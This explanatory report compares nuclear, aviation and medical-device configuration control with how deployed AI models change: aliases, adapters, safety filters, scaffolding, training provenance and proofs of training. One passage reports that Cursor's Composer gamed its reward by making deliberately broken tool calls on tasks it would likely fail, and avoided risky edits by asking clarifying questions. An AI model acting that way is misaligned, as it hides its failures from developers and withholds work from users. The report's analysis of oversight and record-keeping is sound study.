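# Configuration control and recertification after change, compared with continual updates to AI models

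## How certified designs are controlled, and how AI models are built and changed

Configuration management is the engineering practice of recording exactly what a system consists of and controlling every change to it. *Configuration management in nuclear power plants* (2003), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), defines it as identifying and documenting the characteristics of a facility's structures, systems and components, and ensuring that people properly develop, assess, approve, carry out and record any change to them. Nuclear operators and the makers of aircraft and medical devices rely on the practice because a regulator approves a particular design, based on evidence about that design, and somebody has to know whether what is in service still matches it.

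Developers of AI models face the same problem. A company tests a language model, publishes the results and puts the model into service. Later it trains the model further, rewrites its standing instructions or connects it to new tools, and it may not tell users. The published results still describe the system as it was when tested.

### Why an approval belongs to one design

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The FAA's *Type Certificate Data Sheet A16WE* (2005) sets out the conditions and limits under which the Boeing 737 meets the airworthiness rules. For the earliest model, the 737-100, it lists six variants of one Pratt and Whitney engine. A 737-100 with any other engine is outside those conditions, however good the engine is, until someone obtains a further approval. Engineers call the rules,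 analyses and commitments that support such an approval its certification basis or, for a nuclear plant, its licensing basis.

Changes are controlled this strictly because safety evidence depends on details of the design. An accident analysis for a reactor calculates what would happen if, say, a pipe broke, based on the flow from certain pumps and the closing time of certain valves. If the operator changes a pump, the calculation may no longer match the plant. The new pump could well be better, but the operator has no grounds for saying so until someone checks it against what the analysis assumed.

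*Application of Configuration Management in Nuclear Power Plants*, a 2010 IAEA report, centres on a model in which three things must agree: what needs to be in the plant, what is actually there, and what the documents record as being there. When the documents and the design requirements no longer match, the operator cannot be sure that the plant is in a configuration the regulator approved, that its equipment will perform its safety functions, or that the accident analyses remain valid.

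A change to one part of a plant can make another part less safe. The IAEA warns that temporary scaffolding beside safety equipment can take a plant outside its design limits, because the two might collide in an earthquake. Several modifications that are each acceptable alone can together overload a floor or an electrical supply. So once a regulator has approved a design, engineers freeze it, meaning that nobody may alter it informally, and they reassess the safety claim when a change could affect it. If the regulator has to approve the design again, the reassessment becomes recertification.

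### Five functions and one pump

The International Organization for Standardization's guideline ISO 10007 (2017) sets out the usual division of configuration management into planning, configuration identification, change control, configuration status accounting and configuration audit. The engineering standards body SAE also defines five functions in its *EIA649C Configuration Management Standard* (2019). Replacing a failed cooling-water pump illustrates all five ISO functions.

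During *planning*, long before the failure, the operator decides which equipment to put under control, who may approve changes and how much rigour each kind of change needs. The US Department of Energy's *Configuration Management* (2016), a standard for the department's own nuclear facilities, sets safety equipment as the minimum to control. It advises contractors to consider including critical software and firmware, along with anything close enough to important equipment to interfere with it.

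*Identification* means recording what the pump is. The pump is a configuration item, which ISO defines as an entity within a configuration that satisfies an end use function. Its entry might list the make, model number, firmware version, required flow and the range of pressures at which it may switch on. The baseline is the approved description of the whole system at a given moment, and engineers judge later changes against it.

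When a pump breaks, *change control* determines how much scrutiny the replacement needs. The Department of Energy exempts an "equivalent" part, meaning hardware that still meets the design requirements, fits every interface and doesn't affect the safety and design basis. The obvious example is a pump of the same make and model. Even then, the contractor must make sure that the replacement meets the requirements, because vendors sometimes change a component's materials or firmware and keep the model number. Consumables can cause the same problem. *Sources of Changes*, an older text on nuclear plants, gives the example of a purchasing department that buys a slightly different lubricant that the manufacturer considers equivalent.

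Suppose the crew also raises the pressure at which the pump starts from 60 to 62.5 pounds per square inch. If the equipment database gives an acceptable range of 55 to 65, the Department of Energy would not generally ask for a new design analysis, but it would if the new setting were 67. The range defines in advance which settings the design can accept, so the crew only has to check whether the new one falls within it.

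A larger change goes to reviewers from every discipline it might affect, because the person proposing it will often miss something. For example, taking a door off its hinges to get a pump through could weaken fire protection or security. The change package specifies the tests the modified equipment must pass and their acceptance criteria.

*Status accounting* is a running record that, as ISO defines it, covers the configuration information, the status of proposed changes and the progress of approved ones. An engineer can use it to find out at any time which pump is installed and which approved work is still waiting. In an *audit*, someone goes to the pump and compares it with the record. This check matters because the most common configuration problem in a nuclear plant, according to the IAEA, is a mismatch between a design drawing and the installed component.

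All of this depends on the operator knowing every way that changes can occur. The Department of Energy warns that "change mechanisms that are not identified cannot be controlled."

### Certified designs change all the time

Certified products can change often after approval, though people who contrast AI with older technologies often picture them as fixed. In *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices*, Dubin, Enriquez and colleagues (2023) counted later modifications to the 373 high-risk devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved through its strictest route between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021, the FDA had approved 10,776 supplements to those approvals, a median of 2.5 per device per year. The reasons are mostly ordinary. As *Turning Neural Prosthetics Into Viable Products* explains, makers add features, improve manufacturing or replace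 components that have gone out of production.

The FDA sorts these supplements by risk, and the route determines who looks and at what.

| Type of supplement | Typical use | Share of supplements |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day notice or 135-day | Changes to manufacturing, such as sterilisation | 67.3% |
| 180-day | Major design changes, labelling | 16.7% |
| Real-time | Minor design changes | 11.5% |
| Special | Labelling that improves safety | 3.3% |
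| Panel track | New medical uses, some major design changes | 1.2% |

Only the panel-track route requires clinical data. Most changes to design or components, 997 of 1,635, went through the real-time route for minor ones.

It is less clear whether this sorting works well. Dubin and colleagues found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Their study is observational, and heavy use of a device might lead to both more modifications and more recalls. In one of their cases, the FDA approved a design change in 2010 to the bend relief, a part of the HeartMate II implanted heart pump. In 2012 the device underwent a recall of the most serious class because bend reliefs were coming loose. The FDA's database records both events but does not connect them, so a reviewer checking whether an approved change went wrong may have to reconstruct the link by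 hand.

Aviation similarly keeps a single certificate in use for decades. The FAA approved the 737-100 in December 1967. The FAA's *Type Certificate Data Sheet A16WE* (2018) lists fourteen series on that certificate, including two from the MAX generation. In August 2026, after almost a decade of review, the FAA (2026) issued an amended type certificate for another series, the 737 MAX-7. Before approving it, the FAA required changes to the flight-control software, the crew alerting system and the engine anti-ice system.

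Certified designs can change, under rules that determine who must review the changes. US nuclear operators screen their own changes under a federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, and the FDA can authorise some device changes ahead of time in a predetermined change control plan. A nuclear plant can lose the original basis for its design, and the IAEA says the typical cause is inadequate configuration control.

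### How a language model comes to be

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Its input is text, split into fragments called tokens, and its output is a probability for every token that might come next. To write a sentence, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again. Numbers called weights determine the function's behaviour. A large model has many billions of weights, and nobody chooses them individually.

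They come from training, and the longest stretch of it is usually pretraining. The weights start out random. The training software takes passages from an enormous collection of text, has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. With $\theta$ for the weights and $x_1,\dots,x_T$ for the tokens of a passage, training tries to lower the quantity

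$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

In the simplest case, each step updates the weights by $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$, a small move, scaled by $\eta$, in the direction that reduces $L$ fastest. A step can change nearly all the weights at once. The formula has no term for a particular skill or trait, such as chemistry, courtesy or honesty. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers discover what a model can do after training instead of defining it beforehand.

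Fine-tuning is further training that starts from the weights of an existing model. The developer may supply examples of good answers and train the model to predict them. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader might be a second model trained to predict people's preferences, or a program that checks whether code runs. Both methods change the weights, but the product name may stay the same.

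A deployed system also contains parts that a developer can change without touching the weights. The system prompt contains standing instructions that the operator places before whatever the user types, and changing it means editing a paragraph. Scaffolding is the software around the model that lets it search the web, run code, keep notes or work through a task in repeated steps. With the right scaffolding, a model that could otherwise only describe how to delete a file can delete it. Lee and colleagues conclude that nobody can assess a model's safety properties apart from the system around it, so a baseline of the weights alone would omit much of what affects safety.

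A file of model weights is easier to control than a pump in one respect, because engineers can check whether two copies are identical. If the copies differ, it is harder to judge whether the difference is acceptable. An engineer can tell that a measurement of 62.5 is within a specified range of 55 to 65, but individual weights have no specified range.

Lee and colleagues draw a sharper contrast with engineering, between aircraft software that stays frozen after certification and AI systems that evolve continuously. "Frozen" is an overstatement, given what the FAA required of the MAX-7. Their stronger point is that a company that builds a product on another firm's model may have no control over updates to that model and no notice of them. The nearest precedent is the pump with new firmware under an old model number, but the pump's operator can inspect the part itself, while the customer of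 a model that runs on its provider's computers usually sees only the outputs.

### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965. Other industries followed. One common format breaks the case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "this model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack". The evidence might be a set of test results, and the argument explains why those results support the claim.

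Several AI developers now refer to safety cases in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues object that the research behind this trend concentrates on the moment of deployment: the developer tests a finished model, finds no dangerous behaviour and declares it safe to release. In established practice, a safety case begins with development, lasts until decommissioning and draws on design decisions. Aerospace engineers, for example, do not call an aircraft safe merely because it did not crash in testing. The criticism is somewhat harsh, since this young literature does discuss monitoring after release, but it matters a great deal for systems that change. If a safety case consists entirely of tests on one finished model, an update puts all of it in doubt. Evidence about how the developer selects data or limits access is more likely to remain valid.

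If the replacement pump comes from another maker and weighs more, the factory test of the old pump's flow no longer applies. The accident analysis still holds if the new pump delivers at least the flow assumed in the analysis. Someone must redo the earthquake calculation for the mounting, but the operators' training is still valid if the controls are the same. Engineers use the term "change impact analysis" for tracing which evidence a change affects. It works because they know what each piece of evidence depends on.

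Suppose that a developer has good evidence that its model will not help anyone build a weapon, and then fine-tunes the model to write better code. The checks on who may open an account are unaffected. A separate filter that screens the model's answers probably works as before, unless the form of the answers has changed. It is less clear whether the results of the refusal tests still hold, because the training altered the same weights that produced the refusals, even though none of the new data concerned weapons. The developer can rerun every test after each update, which takes time and money, or it can argue that some of the earlier results still apply. To make that argument, it needs a defensible way to decide which of the old evidence still counts after a change.

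## Listing every part of a deployed AI system that can change

To determine which old test results are still valid after an update, an engineer needs a list of the parts the update could have changed. Several firms may share control of a deployed language model, and many of its parts have no version number a customer can see.

### The model and the machines that run it

The weights are the obvious first entry. Further training changes them, and so in effect does an adapter, a small set of extra numbers that the serving software combines with weights that stay as they were. In the common "low-rank" kind, a table of weights $W$ becomes

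$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are much thinner tables. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 8 adds only 65,536 numbers. The original file still matches the copy that somebody tested, so anyone who checks only that file will miss the adapter. Customers who pay a provider to fine-tune a model need to record their own adapters. For some models the question doesn't arise: OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for that model, lists fine-tuning as unsupported.

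Numerical precision is the number of bits the software uses for each weight. Storing the weights in fewer bits, called quantization, saves the host money but shifts nearly every weight slightly, because four bits can distinguish only 16 values, compared with 65,536 for sixteen bits. When OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model in June 2025, Ted Sanders, a research manager there, said that the company had not quantized it and would give a changed model a new name (quoted in Willison, 2025), but customers could not check this themselves.

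The code and chips used for inference, or running a trained model, also affect its output. Computers round as they add, so the order of additions can change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. A faster program that adds in a different order can therefore change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

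OpenAI's *Changelog* for developers lists several changes of this sort to models whose names stayed the same. In February 2026 the company made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by optimising its inference software, and said that the weights were the same. In March it fixed a small bug in the part of GPT-5.4 that processes images and told customers they didn't need to do anything. On 25 September it fixed a similar bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but this time it advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. Both models were three days old, and anyone who had already tested them on images had results for a slightly different system.

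OpenAI once offered an identifier for this layer, called the "system fingerprint". *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (OpenAI, 2023) introduced it as a code returned with each answer that stood for the combination of weights, infrastructure and settings behind that answer. OpenAI expected to update the relevant settings a few times a year. However, one model name could have several fingerprints at once. *AI model fingerprints are not unique*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, reports that four requests to the same name returned two different codes. OpenAI now marks the fingerprint as deprecated in its API reference, the manual for programmers who send requests to its models.

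Sampling settings control how the software picks a token from the model's probabilities. The best known is temperature, $T$. If the model gives token $i$ a score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If two tokens' scores are one point apart, the higher-scoring token is 2.7 times as likely as the other at a temperature of $T=1$ and 7.4 times as likely at $T=0.5$. Changing the temperature can therefore make a rare bad answer more or less rare without changing the weights. Application developers have usually been able to choose the temperature, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom values, so OpenAI controls it there. OpenAI also sets the default for how much a model reasons before it answers, which was "medium" for GPT-5, "none" for GPT-5.1 and "medium" again for GPT-5.5. A developer who upgraded from one of these models to the next without specifying this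 setting would have changed both the model and how much it reasoned.

Routing software selects which model, or which copy of a model, answers a request. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a commercial gateway that sends requests for that model to whichever of three hosts is healthy. The hosts may well use the same weights, but their inference code and filters could differ.

### What surrounds the model

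The developer of an application normally controls its system prompt, but a model upgrade can change the effect of a prompt that no one has edited. OpenAI warned developers in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 changes how its interface handles the field for top-level instructions.

Safety filters are often separate, smaller models that screen what goes into and comes out of the main one. The provider runs some, and the application's developer may add more. They are listed separately in the inventory because loosening a filter can let the public see answers that were blocked the day before, even if the main model hasn't changed. A filter's name may also point to different versions over time, as with `omni-moderation-latest`, the example screening model in OpenAI's reference. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring that checks an agent's work for signs of misalignment and can stop a conversation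 for review.

Tools and scaffolding can change in the middle of a task. In September 2026 OpenAI began to offer agents that run inside scaffolding it manages. Since 30 October, developers using the service have been able to replace the tool list during a session, and some replacements take effect the next time the software calls the model. A single conversation can therefore contain two configurations, so a log with one version number per conversation would be wrong. If another company operates a tool, that company can also change what the tool does without renaming it.

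Retrieved data are the documents that the software looks up and places in the model's input. Search results can differ from one day to the next. In November 2026 OpenAI released configurations for clinical questions, in which web searches draw on a dedicated index of medical sources. The index narrows what the model might read, but it still belongs on the list.

Stored memory, meaning notes kept from earlier sessions, changes as people use the system. Two colleagues with the same assistant may have different configurations within hours. Nobody can freeze the contents without removing the feature, but a baseline can fix the rules for what the software may store, how long it may keep it and who can delete it. The range of acceptable pressures for the cooling-water pump similarly set limits without fixing an exact value.

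The table describes a typical system that customers reach over the internet. A firm that runs published weights on its own computers can see and control much more of the system.

| Configuration item | Who usually controls it | How often it can change | What version information a customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Model provider | Weeks or months; hours in some products | A model name |
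| Adapters | Whoever did the fine-tuning | With each fine-tuning run | An identifier, if the customer ordered it |
| Numerical precision | Host | Whenever the host alters its service | Usually none |
| Inference code and hardware | Host | Several times a year or more | Usually none, apart from occasional announcements |
| Sampling settings | Application developer or provider | With every request | The values the developer sends |
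| Routing | Provider, gateway or application | With every request | Sometimes the name of the model that answered |
| System prompt | Application developer | At any time | Full text for its author, usually none for users |
| Safety filters | Provider and application developer | At any time | Usually none for the provider's own |
| Tools and scaffolding | Application developer, provider, tool operators | At any time, even within a session | Good for the developer's own code, poor for the rest |
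| Retrieved data | Owner of the database or search engine | Continuously | A date or version, if the owner keeps one |
| Stored memory | The application and its users | With use | Sometimes the contents, rarely a version |

### Snapshots and aliases

The provider addresses the first row with snapshots. OpenAI tells developers that snapshots let them "lock in a specific version of the model" so that performance and behaviour stay consistent. An alias is a name that the provider can later point at a different snapshot, so software that uses an alias may get a new model even though the customer has changed nothing.

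OpenAI's alias `chat-latest` points to the model currently used in ChatGPT. The company released it on 5 May 2026 and had updated it five times by 24 November, at intervals of 23 to 62 days. OpenAI recommends other models for production. Its *API Overview* warns that behaviour can differ between snapshots, and advises developers to use pinned versions and run their own evaluations. A model can also change while the version number in its name stays the same, as when OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and for developers on 28 May.

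Anthropic makes the firmest promise of the three companies. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, each model ID refers to one fixed set of weights for as long as the ID exists, and an updated model gets a new ID. The names are easy to misread, because `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version, while `claude-sonnet-4-6`, which has the same format, is itself a snapshot. In late 2025 Anthropic said it typically moved aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot.

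Google says that its "stable" models "usually don't change". It points model names that end in "latest" to each new release, and promises two weeks' notice by email before doing so. According to a copy of Google's changelog at Tech Dev Notes (2026), `gemini-flash-latest` moved to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May 2026. Two weeks is enough time to rerun an automated test suite, but probably not to redo a clinical study.

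Users can't always look up which model an alias points to. Anthropic's *Ein Modell abrufen*, a German page of its API manual, describes a request that returns the model ID behind an alias. A contributor to *More detailed information about models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, complains that the equivalent request in OpenAI's API doesn't show this.

Even a true snapshot fixes only some of the parts in the table. Anthropic states that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a fixed model can change, and that these updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. It tells customers who notice a difference under an unchanged ID that an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. In *Choosing a model*, Anthropic also promised in 2025 that snapshots with the same date were identical on every company's cloud. That promise is useful but covers only the model,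 and each cloud may surround the model with different software. The snapshot also excludes the prompt, tools, data and memory, so a customer who has pinned a model has a baseline for only that component.

### A new version every few hours

Some products replace their weights far more often than `chat-latest` does. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has a model called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain how the company trains it by reinforcement learning on what users do. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25 and silence scores zero. If a user would accept a suggestion with probability $p$, the expected score for showing it is

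$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model does best by staying silent whenever $p$ is below a quarter.

The method needs data from the current version of the model. After each adjustment, the suggestions already collected come from the previous version, so Cursor has to release the new one to users to collect fresh data. Each round took 1.5 to 2 hours. At the 400 million requests a day that Jackson and colleagues report, each version would handle roughly 25 to 33 million. Because release is part of the training process, there is no finished model to approve beforehand. If the cycle ran round the clock, Cursor would release about a dozen new versions during a safety test that took a day.

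Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that writes and edits code as an agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report shipping a new version as often as every five hours. Users see only a setting called "Auto". Cursor runs each candidate through its test suites before release to check for significant regressions, so this is a fast form of change control.

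Not every version of Composer behaved as Cursor wanted. Cursor had been discarding examples in which Composer called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to escape the penalty for failure by making broken calls on tasks it would probably fail. Through monitoring, Cursor also found that Composer had begun asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits. When weights change this quickly, a baseline has to include what stays the same between versions, such as the scoring rule and the tests a candidate must pass. A change to the scoring rule may well matter more than any single new set of weights.

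### Where the system ends

Composer also shows that one product can depend on several firms. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor trained it on top of an open-source model, using infrastructure from Fireworks. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* describes how Cursor trained Composer 2.5 inside a simulated copy of its own scaffolding and tools. Test results for that model therefore partly reflect the scaffolding. GPT-6 Astra runs in at least two sets of scaffolding. OpenAI updated its own, Codex, alongside the model's release, and a customer put the same model into another, Devin. A safety test in Codex is weak evidence about Devin if the two give the model different tools or permissions.

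One way to draw the boundary is by ownership, with each firm responsible for the parts it can change. This is practical because a firm can't freeze or audit another firm's servers, but it leaves nobody responsible for how the parts work together. A model that sometimes misreads instructions may be harmless in a chat window, and a tool that deletes files may be safe when used carefully, but if someone connects the two, a misread instruction could delete the wrong files.

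A better rule is to start from the safety claim and list every part whose change could make that claim false, whoever owns the part. Aviation already does this. For example, the 737's certificate lists its engines by exact variant, even though another manufacturer makes them. The firm making the claim doesn't need to control every part, but for each one it needs a recorded version, a promise that it will be notified of changes, or its own test.

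Suppose a clinic uses an assistant to draft letters to patients, and the assistant's maker has built it on one of OpenAI's clinical configurations. The claim "no draft recommends an unsafe dose" depends on OpenAI's weights, scaffolding and medical index, the maker's prompt and the clinic's own records. The clinic cannot see the versions of most of these. The claim "no letter goes out until a clinician has approved it" depends on the code that sends letters and on who has permission to use it, which the maker and the clinic can put under ordinary change control. The second claim would still hold if OpenAI replaced the model, although it would protect patients less if the clinicians had stopped reading the drafts.

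## Recording what was built: configuration status accounting and training provenance

Version numbers are of little use to the clinic unless someone also keeps the old versions and records what changed between them and why. Configuration status accounting has to keep all this in a form that someone who wasn't there can search years later. For an AI model, much of the record concerns the provenance of the weights, meaning the data, code, parent models and training steps that produced them.

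### What an aerospace record holds

NASA expects status accounting to track every deviation and waiver, and the outcome of each problem found in an audit, as well as configurations and changes. A waiver is written permission to miss a requirement. It doesn't change the baseline, so the record has to contain both the requirement and the waiver.

The European space standard ECSS (2008), since revised, distinguishes the as-designed list, which gives a product's current design, from the as-built list, which gives what the supplier actually built and tested under each serial number. Two satellites of the same design can differ if the factory runs out of one connector and uses another. Boeing requires firms that supply assemblies of their own design to send the as-built list before shipping and explain every difference from the design. Later repairs and upgrades change the unit again, so engineers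 also record its as-maintained configuration.

The serial number links these lists. *MIL-HDBK-61A*, an earlier edition of the US Department of Defense's guidance, describes a system in which a query on any serial number returns the configuration of that unit, and of any component inside it, as designed, built, delivered or modified. For software, the query should work for any date. Engineers also search in the opposite direction. If a batch of valves turns out to be cracked, they find every aircraft that contains a valve from that batch. ECSS requires an extra mark on any item accepted with a major defect, so that a mechanic can find the approval document.

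For software, ECSS includes compilers and linkers in the baseline. These programs turn source code into something a machine can run, and the same source code can produce a different program if the compiler changes. Training software poses the same problem on a larger scale.

### The same record for a model

Copies of a weights file stay identical, unlike aircraft of one design, which come to differ as mechanics repair them. A developer therefore needs one as-built record per training run. The as-designed record is the training plan. The as-built record covers what happened during the run, including batches skipped after a crash and settings an engineer changed halfway through. Each deployment needs its own as-maintained record, because adapters, numerical precision and prompts can differ between deployments.

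Most entries can be hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 64 characters long in a common version called SHA-256. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. The record can therefore use a hash to identify an exact dataset or set of weights without containing it.

Suppose the maker of the clinic's letter-drafting assistant switches to a model with published weights and fine-tunes it in-house. The record for an invented release, Letters 2.3, might look like the one below. In it, a commit is a saved, numbered state of a program's code, and a random seed is the number software uses to generate its "random" choices, such as the order of the training data.

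| What to record | Entry for Letters 2.3 |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the released file |
| Parent checkpoint | Letters 2.2, by hash |
| Training data | Dataset 14, with a hash and a source for each of 41,000 letters |
| Data filters | Commit of the filter code, and a list of the 2,600 letters it removed |
| Code and machines | Commit of the training code, library versions, type and number of chips |
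| Settings and seeds | 600 steps on example letters, then 100 of reinforcement learning; learning rates; seeds |
| Reward model or grader | Hash of the model that scored the drafts, and the text of its instructions |
| Training environment | Version of the simulated patient-records system; every draft and its score |
| Deviations | Restart from step 400 after a hardware fault; 12 batches skipped |
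| Evaluation runs | Test versions, settings and raw outputs, each tied to the hash of the weights tested |
| Approvals | Who approved the release, on what date and on which results |
| Deployments | Each clinic, with dates, numerical precision and prompt version |

The evaluation entries need the hash because a developer may test one checkpoint and release another, perhaps after a few more training steps or quantization. Without the hash, a reader can't tell whether the safety results apply to the weights that generate patients' letters.

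In May, a pharmacist discovers that 300 of the letters from one hospital gave doses of a blood thinner in the wrong unit. An auditor needs to know which releases were trained on those letters and where they are running. A search of the record for the 300 hashes finds them in datasets 12 and 13, which were used to train Letters 2.1 and 2.2. Letters 2.3 also traces back to the faulty letters, because its training started from the weights of Letters 2.2. Checking only its data would miss this, since dataset 14 leaves that hospital out.

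The maker trained another release, Letters 3.0, directly from the published model, which is unaffected by the wrong doses. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of published models, counts a model as derived from another only if it inherits that model's weights, so by that definition Letters 3.0 is not derived from the earlier releases. However, some of its training examples are drafts that Letters 2.2 wrote, and those drafts could have passed on the wrong doses. The auditor can find this connection only because the record gives a source for every letter. The auditor now has four releases to examine, and the deployment entries show which clinics to call.

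### What developers publish

Few public models have a record nearly this detailed. The usual document is a model card, in which the developer describes the model's purpose, training data, test results and limitations. An AI bill of materials, commonly in CycloneDX or SPDX format, puts similar information into fields that software can search. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the AI profile of SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024, which has fields for identifiers, versions, data sources, training configurations and known risks. Neither format ensures that the entries are complete or accurate.

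Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an open-source tool to generate CycloneDX bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The tool gave the bills an average of 54 out of 100 points for completeness. That score is generous because 20 of the points are for basic fields such as the format and serial number, which every bill had. Only 39% of the bills named any training dataset, 25% gave training settings and 10% had anything on safety risks. Nearly all had a description, but all except 211 of the descriptions were placeholder text.

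Some of the gap may come from the tool. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, which is hard to believe, and Erfan and colleagues accept that its extraction rules may affect the results. The figures are best read as a measure of what a program can find, which is still the relevant measure for an auditor who has to search thousands of models for one faulty dataset.

Lineage records are no better. Hugging Face has a field for naming a model's parent, but according to Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, it is optional and nobody verifies it. They cite an earlier measurement in which more than 60% of the models on the site documented no parent. Developers who do name a parent put it in different places. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) gives examples of models whose parent is named only in a configuration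 file and others whose parent is named only in the accompanying text.

Gaps like these can lead to public disputes. In July 2025 an anonymous group compared the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and reported a correlation of 0.927 in how the spread of the weights varied from layer to layer. Correlations between unrelated models are typically between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's, and no neutral party could repeat the comparison.

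Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool for such cases. Fine-tuning hardly changes the overall direction of a model's weights, so the tool can usually recognise a parent from a sample of 100 to 300 megabytes. In a small but encouraging test with 15 real models and eight possible parents, it picked the right parent in all 13 cases where there was one to find, and made no false matches. It can't detect distillation, meaning training on another model's outputs, because no weights pass between the models. It would therefore miss the link between Letters 2.2 and Letters 3.0.

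### Signatures and attestations

A digital signature makes later tampering with a record detectable. The developer computes a hash of a file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the result. ECSS gives two reasons for signing engineering documents electronically: nobody can alter a document unnoticed after its approval, and its author can't deny responsibility for it. Signed weights offer the same benefits to a customer who downloads them. A customer who uses the model only through a provider's interface never receives the file, so they have no hash to check.

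A signature doesn't show how the developer made the weights or whether a signed list of datasets is true. Build attestations go further because the training software produces the signed statement during the run, so the developer can't simply write it afterwards. Erfan and colleagues describe several such systems, including AIBoMGen, which records hashes of the datasets, details of the computing environment and the resulting model as training proceeds.

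A developer who controls the training machines could still tamper with the software that writes the attestation. Systems such as Atlas therefore use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that is meant to keep out even the machine's owner. This is fast, but Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) note in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* that everyone then has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the way it built the seal. An attestation also can't establish that a file's label is accurate. It could prove that Letters 2.1 was trained on dataset 12, but it wouldn't show that some of the doses in that dataset were in the wrong unit.

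### Why nobody can simply run the training again

An outsider could try to check a record by repeating the training and comparing hashes, but the hashes would usually differ even if the developer had been honest. Chips working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. These tiny differences accumulate because each training step starts from the weights the last step produced. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call this noise irreducible and say that no two runs end with exactly the same weights. They add that a government that repeated every run would need as much computing power as all the developers combined.

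The word "irreducible" now looks too strong. Xia and colleagues cite work that removes hardware randomness so that separate parties can compare results. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, save the compiled program for each training step, which lets software replay the step exactly. But a checker may need the same kind of chips as the developer, and repeating the training still incurs its full cost.

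Reinforcement learning on live users is even harder to reproduce, because the users won't react the same way twice. Nobody could rerun the training of Cursor's Tab model from its code and seeds alone. The developer has to store every output and every score, as in the "training environment" row for Letters 2.3. A checker can then repeat the weight updates, but not the user interactions that led to them.

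### Proofs of training

Researchers have tried to make checking cheaper than repeating the whole run. In proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021, the developer saves a checkpoint every $k$ steps along with the data used in between. A checker picks a checkpoint $W_t$, redoes the next $k$ steps to get $W'_{t+k}$, and accepts that stretch if

$$d(W_{t+k},\, W'_{t+k}) < \delta,$$

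where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights and $\delta$ is a tolerance. The tolerance has to be larger than ordinary hardware noise, or the checker would reject honest runs. Storage is a cost too: according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), each checkpoint of a large model may take up terabytes.

Someone who has stolen the final weights can invent a series of checkpoints leading to them, spaced so closely that every gap is smaller than the tolerance $\delta$. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that an early version of this attack worked only against lax settings, then built attacks that needed less computation and worked across settings. The original scheme saved effort by checking only the largest updates, so a forger could influence which steps it checked. Fang and colleagues, a group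 that includes the scheme's inventors, concluded that nobody can prove such a check secure until researchers understand optimisation in deep learning better.

*PoLO* (2025) presents a later scheme in which checking a proof takes 1.5% to 10% of the effort of training, and forging one takes 1.1 to 4 times as much effort as honest training. This would deter a thief, who wants to avoid the effort of training, but a developer who wants to hide a data source might be willing to do the extra work.

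Choi and colleagues therefore set a higher standard, which they call proof of training data: the check should defeat anyone with a feasible amount of computing power. Their method takes the random seed from the data itself. For documents $d_1,\dots,d_n$ and a hash function $H$, the seed is

$$s = H\big(H(d_1)\circ H(d_2)\circ\dots\circ H(d_n)\circ r\big),$$

where $\circ$ joins strings together and $r$ is a short random number that the developer chooses. The seed fixes both the starting weights and the order of the documents. If the developer later swaps even one document in the declared dataset, the whole order changes and no longer fits the saved checkpoints.

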